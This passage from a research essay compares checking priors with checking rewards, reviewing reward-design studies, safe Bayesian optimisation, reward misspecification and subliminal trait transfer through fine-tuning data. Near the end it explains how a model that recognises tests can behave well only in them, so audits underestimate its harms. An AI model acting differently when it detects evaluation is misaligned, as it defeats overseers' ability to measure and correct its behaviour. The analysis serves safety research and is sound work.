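The threshold may have to be extremely small. If the shortest program for the courier's behaviour had only 1,000 bits, its prior probability would be about $10^{-301}$, and a 1% chance of failure would require $\alpha$ to be below about $10^{-303}$. This is less impractical than it looks. If each observation counts against a false model as strongly as one careful walk did in the vase example, about 540 observations would remove a model that had the same prior probability as the true one. If the program had a million bits, this would take about half a million observations. But observations don't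 remove models that agree with the true one on everything seen so far, and these models' disagreements in new situations cause most of the requests for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cube of the robot's probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. The probability can therefore exceed 10% at only a finite number of steps. That number can still be very large, and someone has to be available to answer.

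The demonstrator also has to be trustworthy. If the courier breaks a vase once in a million deliveries, the robot can break vases more often than that and stay within its budget, and if its reward is heavy-tailed, it can still exploit things he does very rarely. The strongest protection covers only what the demonstrator never does. A corpus written by millions of people is therefore a poor demonstrator, since it contains examples of almost everything a designer might want to rule out. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent a system from doing much better than people do, which Cohen and colleagues accept as a limitation.

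The largest obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator because they had no tractable version of it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate its set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis. Rudner and colleagues' results support this caution, since combining several networks did not fully prevent false certainty away from the training data.

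In theory, then, a designer can nearly always satisfy the first condition by including every computable model. In practice, she has to use a set of models small enough for a computer to handle, and must again ask whether the courier is among them.

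## Can a prior be checked before it is relied on?

SOOPER depends on its cautious policy being safe, and the pessimistic imitator depends on the courier being among its models. These conditions would matter less if a designer could check in advance whether her prior meets them. Defenders of priors say she can, and that doing so is easier than finding the faults in a reward. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of designers the same task, ask one for a reward and the other for a prior, and count the faults each group missed. The closest studies look at only one side of this comparison.

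### How often experts write faulty rewards

Most practitioners write a reward, train on it, look at the result and adjust the reward's numbers. In a survey for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

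Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward in an hour. The task was to train a character in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another, to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The character could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added further rewards or penalties.

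The researchers calculated the best policy for each expert's reward in all 12 arrangements of food and water. Although the task was very simple, only 47% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in opposite corners, compared with 83% when they were in adjacent corners.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. A character that stays by the water earns about half a point per step. Eating earns it about 5 extra points, half a point per step for the roughly ten steps before it gets thirsty again. If the water is nine steps from the food, the character then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning about 5 points less than if it had stayed by the water. It may also get thirsty on the way to the food and gain nothing. The best policy is therefore to stay by the water and never eat.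 If the water is only three steps from the food, the character loses less than 2 points on the walk back, so the trip is worth making.

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Looking at training runs did not reliably help either. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, changing the discount rate almost completely changed which of 5,196 rewards worked best. A training run therefore tests a reward together with an algorithm, much as a prior predictive check tests a prior together with a likelihood.

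The study covers one artificial task with a short deadline, so the 53% may not carry over to professional projects. The researchers' program found the faults easily because it could solve the grid exactly and they had a definition of success to compare with. Larger tasks have neither advantage, but some tools help. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments likely to expose a bad reward. In tests with simulated designers, this worked better than picking environments at random or picking difficult-looking ones. One useful environment was a road with only two other cars, where the reward made a self-driving car crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a reward's ranking of behaviour with a person's, but warns that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really thinks.

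### A safety guarantee that depends on an unknown number

Bayesian optimisation is a way to tune a system with few trials, and its safe versions use a prior that the designer sets by hand. Suppose the delivery robot has to find the best speed for passing the vase. Let $f(a)$ be its clearance in centimetres at speed $a$, and suppose that it must never try a speed with a clearance below $h$. A Gaussian process gives an estimate $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$ for every speed. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015, tries only speeds that it considers safe according to the interval

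$$\mu(a) \pm z\,\sigma(a)$$

and a limit on how fast $f$ can change. The guarantee requires this interval to contain the true clearance at every speed. For that, $z$ has to be at least $B$ plus a term for measurement noise, where $B$ is an upper bound on a quantity called the norm of $f$. If $f$ is a sum of bumps, $f(a) = \sum_i c_i\,k(a, a_i)$, the norm is given by

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j c_i\,c_j\,k(a_i, a_j)$$

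Here $k$ is the kernel, the part of the prior that determines how similar the clearance should be at two speeds. With a typical kernel, one bump of height 5 has a norm of 5, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 7.1. The norm therefore depends on the whole function, including its shape at untested speeds.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets engineers calculate a number from the knowledge they realistically have. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on a bound on this norm. Programmers have usually avoided the problem by setting $z$ to 2, 3 or 4, but the proof then no longer applies.

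To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. For the versions that used the theoretical formula, they set the allowed failure probability to 1%.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
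| Bound guessed too low ($B = 2.5$) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Correct bound ($B = 10$) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Bound guessed too high ($B = 20$) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Replacement without a norm bound | 0% | 0% | 0.018% |

The low guess would be hard to catch. A designer who tested it on many typical functions might approve it because its average failure rate is within the permitted 1%, even though it fails 13% of the time on the worst function. A high guess is safe, but with a bound of 20, more than two thirds of the runs never started.

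Their replacement, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe speed to try next. For safety it relies on two numbers, the largest possible measurement error $E$ and the fastest rate $L$ at which the clearance can change with speed (a Lipschitz constant). After measuring a clearance of $y$ at speed $a$, the robot may try speed $a'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|a' - a| \ge h$$

The true clearance at $a$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,|a' - a|$ between $a$ and $a'$, so the clearance at $a'$ is at least $y - E - L\,|a' - a|$. Suppose the robot measures a clearance of 12 cm at 0.5 metres per second, the error is at most 1 cm, and the clearance shrinks by at most 30 cm for each extra metre per second. If the minimum allowed clearance is 2 cm, the robot can safely go up to 0.8 metres per second. This guarantee holds even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong.

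LoSBO makes fewer assumptions, but it isn't proven to find the best speed, and somebody still has to know $L$. The robot can't safely estimate $L$ from scratch, because the trials it would need must already be safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so their results show that the method works with a valid limit but don't show that practitioners would choose one. LoSBO's advantage is that an engineer can judge whether 30 cm is a reasonable figure, while hardly anyone can judge a norm of 10. SOOPER's theorem also needs limits on how fast things change, so the same advice applies to it.

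Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, still used a bound on the norm but estimated it from data. Their program generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of the largest norms among them as the bound. With about 93 functions, the designer can be 95% confident that the bound has a 95% chance of being high enough. They report better performance and safety than earlier methods in simulations and on a real pendulum. But the proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones, and the designer chooses how large the random functions' coefficients can be. The method therefore replaces a guess about the norm with an assumption that the random functions resemble the true one.

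### Noticing that no available reward fits

A prior over rewards can fail because the right reward is missing from its support. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this by itself, because it only compares hypotheses in that support. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer both the reward and $\alpha$, which sets how reliably people choose the better action, instead of fixing $\alpha$ in advance. If people seem to act almost at random under every reward the robot considers, the right one is probably missing.

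Suppose the delivery robot knows only about speed, so the careful route is worth 2 and the shortcut 3. A person then takes the careful route with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha}}$$

which is never more than one half. After ten careful walks in a row, the best-fitting value of $\alpha$ is 0, which means that speed explains nothing about her choices. The robot can then stop and ask, or keep its old plan instead of drawing a false conclusion.

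Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent rewards based on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to assign high confidence to the right reward. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it assigned low confidence to every reward it had.

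The method sometimes failed when the person started in a different position, although the arm's route began and ended in the same places. Some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A delivery robot whose model includes rugs but not vases would make the same mistake if every vase stood on a rug. The method also gave a false alarm. The robot's model included distance from the table, but its formula favoured lowering the cup at once, while people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore produced low confidence, although all 12 together pointed to the right reward.

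In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When they corrected the angle of the cup and the robot's model didn't include that feature, the version that estimated its own confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. When the model did include the feature being corrected, the two versions did about equally well. People also reported less unwanted learning with the version that estimated its confidence, but they did not rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because the robot had learned to ignore corrections it couldn't interpret but hadn't learned what they meant.

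The check takes a few dozen interactions, some with known answers so that the researchers could calibrate the detector for corrections. A longer list of candidate rewards would be less likely to omit the right one, but it would also make it easier for some wrong reward to fit. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with such a list would need far more varied input to detect a problem.

### Options the person never had

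To learn from a choice, a robot also has to assume what else the person could have chosen. If it assumes she could have taken the shortcut past the vase, then seeing her walk around raises the probability that she cares about the vase from 50% to 79%. But if the shortcut was locked, her walk is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path she could think of, and the robot inferred her reward from a list of paths it wrongly assumed she had considered. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

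| Who has the best path on their list | The robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Too short | 0.04 |
| Both | Too long | −0.04 |
| Both | Each has paths the other lacks | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Each has paths the other lacks | 2.059 |

When both lists contained the best path, mistakes cancelled out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. So if every pair of lists is as likely as its mirror image, the expected regret is zero. Individual mistakes still mattered, with regrets ranging from −1.1 to 1.2 when each list had paths that the other lacked. Real designers may also err mostly in one direction, for instance by assuming that people notice every option, in which case their mistakes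 would not cancel out.

The worst results came when the robot's list of possible paths included good ones the person had never considered and left out the bad ones she had rejected. In one case, she chose between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the paths on the robot's list, hers was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long path through lava, which moved its belief directly away from the truth.

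Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the robot's list more likely to include what the person rejected, but the robot can still infer a badly wrong reward. This happened in another of their examples, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and the robot's list included other paths as well. A longer list also makes wrong assumptions harder to detect. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot's assumptions must be wrong, but this can never happen if the list includes everything.

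### Reading the training data is not enough

Pretrained priors have no short list of hypotheses to inspect, but developers can at least look at the training data. Subliminal learning shows that this check can fail. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. A second model, fine-tuned only on such sequences, sometimes picked up the obsession. The data never mentioned cats, so nobody could have found the trait by reading them.

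A simplified model suggests how this can happen. Suppose a student model starts with parameters $\theta$, and its teacher has parameters $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ includes the love of cats. Suppose also that each model's output for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of features, $\phi(x)$ multiplied by the parameters. One training step towards the teacher's outputs on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ changes the student by

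$$\Delta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\,\big(\phi(x_i)^\top \delta\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply by $\delta$:

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(x_i)^\top \delta\big)^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the inputs are about, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Whether the student also develops a preference for cats depends on how much the features for numbers overlap with those for pets. The argument assumes that both models start from the same parameters. It also treats the teacher's instruction as a small change in parameters, which is at best an approximation.

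Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation, the restricted form of fine-tuning that also limited the experiments on reward models. If this is right, full training on the same data may be less risky. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models. The experiments show that clean-looking data can carry a trait, but they used data from a single teacher. A pretraining corpus mixes millions of sources, so the experiments don't show that ordinary corpora often carry traits this way.

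### Audits and models that recognise them

If reading the data is not enough, developers have to test the model itself. An audit puts the model in situations where an unwanted disposition would show and counts how often it appears. The result depends heavily on which situations the auditor chooses. OpenAI's midtraining documents had an effect on questions close to their content but hardly any on longer tasks. The dispatcher that Baines and colleagues trained still endorsed its charter after it stopped following it.

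Audits are weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and breaks the vase in 2% of ordinary deliveries. Suppose also that it recognises nine out of ten tests, perhaps because the room looks artificial, and never breaks the vase in those. The audit will then find a rate of about 0.2%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 2%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can distinguish it from a model that is always careful.

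A model can behave well in a test it recognizes without trying to deceive anyone. Text about AI describes many tests and the answers a good system gives, so the model may have learned how an AI behaves when tested. Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by copying real use, as OpenAI did when it based tests on real ChatGPT conversations. This is easier for a chat than for a long task with tools, where the auditor has to imitate a whole working environment and can't let the model do real damage.

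Another option is to look inside the model, for instance for the feature that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment. This check doesn't depend entirely on how the model behaves in the test, but someone must find the feature first, and the model's internal activity may also change when it recognises a test.

### The cost of a check

How a check of a prior compares with a check of a reward depends on what kind of prior it is.

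| Prior | Best check available | Cost compared with checking a reward |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that can run by itself | Run it and label the harm | Lower, because nobody has to train anything first, unless the harm is very rare |
| A limit on how fast something changes | Ask engineers who know the system | Lower, but a wrong answer may show only after an accident |
| A bound on a function's norm | None that is reliable without further assumptions | No fair comparison, because practitioners can't judge the number |
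| A list of possible rewards | See whether any of them explains what people do | Similar, because both need people's judgements in varied situations |
| A pretrained model | Audit its behaviour in realistic situations | Probably higher, because the possible faults are so varied |

The claim that priors are easier to check therefore holds for simple policies and for assumptions stated in familiar units, but it is mostly unproven for pretrained models, which supply most of the priors in use today. Such a model is easy to run, but it is hard to decide what to test it for. The experts who got four numbers wrong had a one-line definition of success, which a program could use to find their mistakes. An auditor of a pretrained model has to list unwanted dispositions instead, and can forget to include breaking vases as easily as a reward designer can forget to penalize it.
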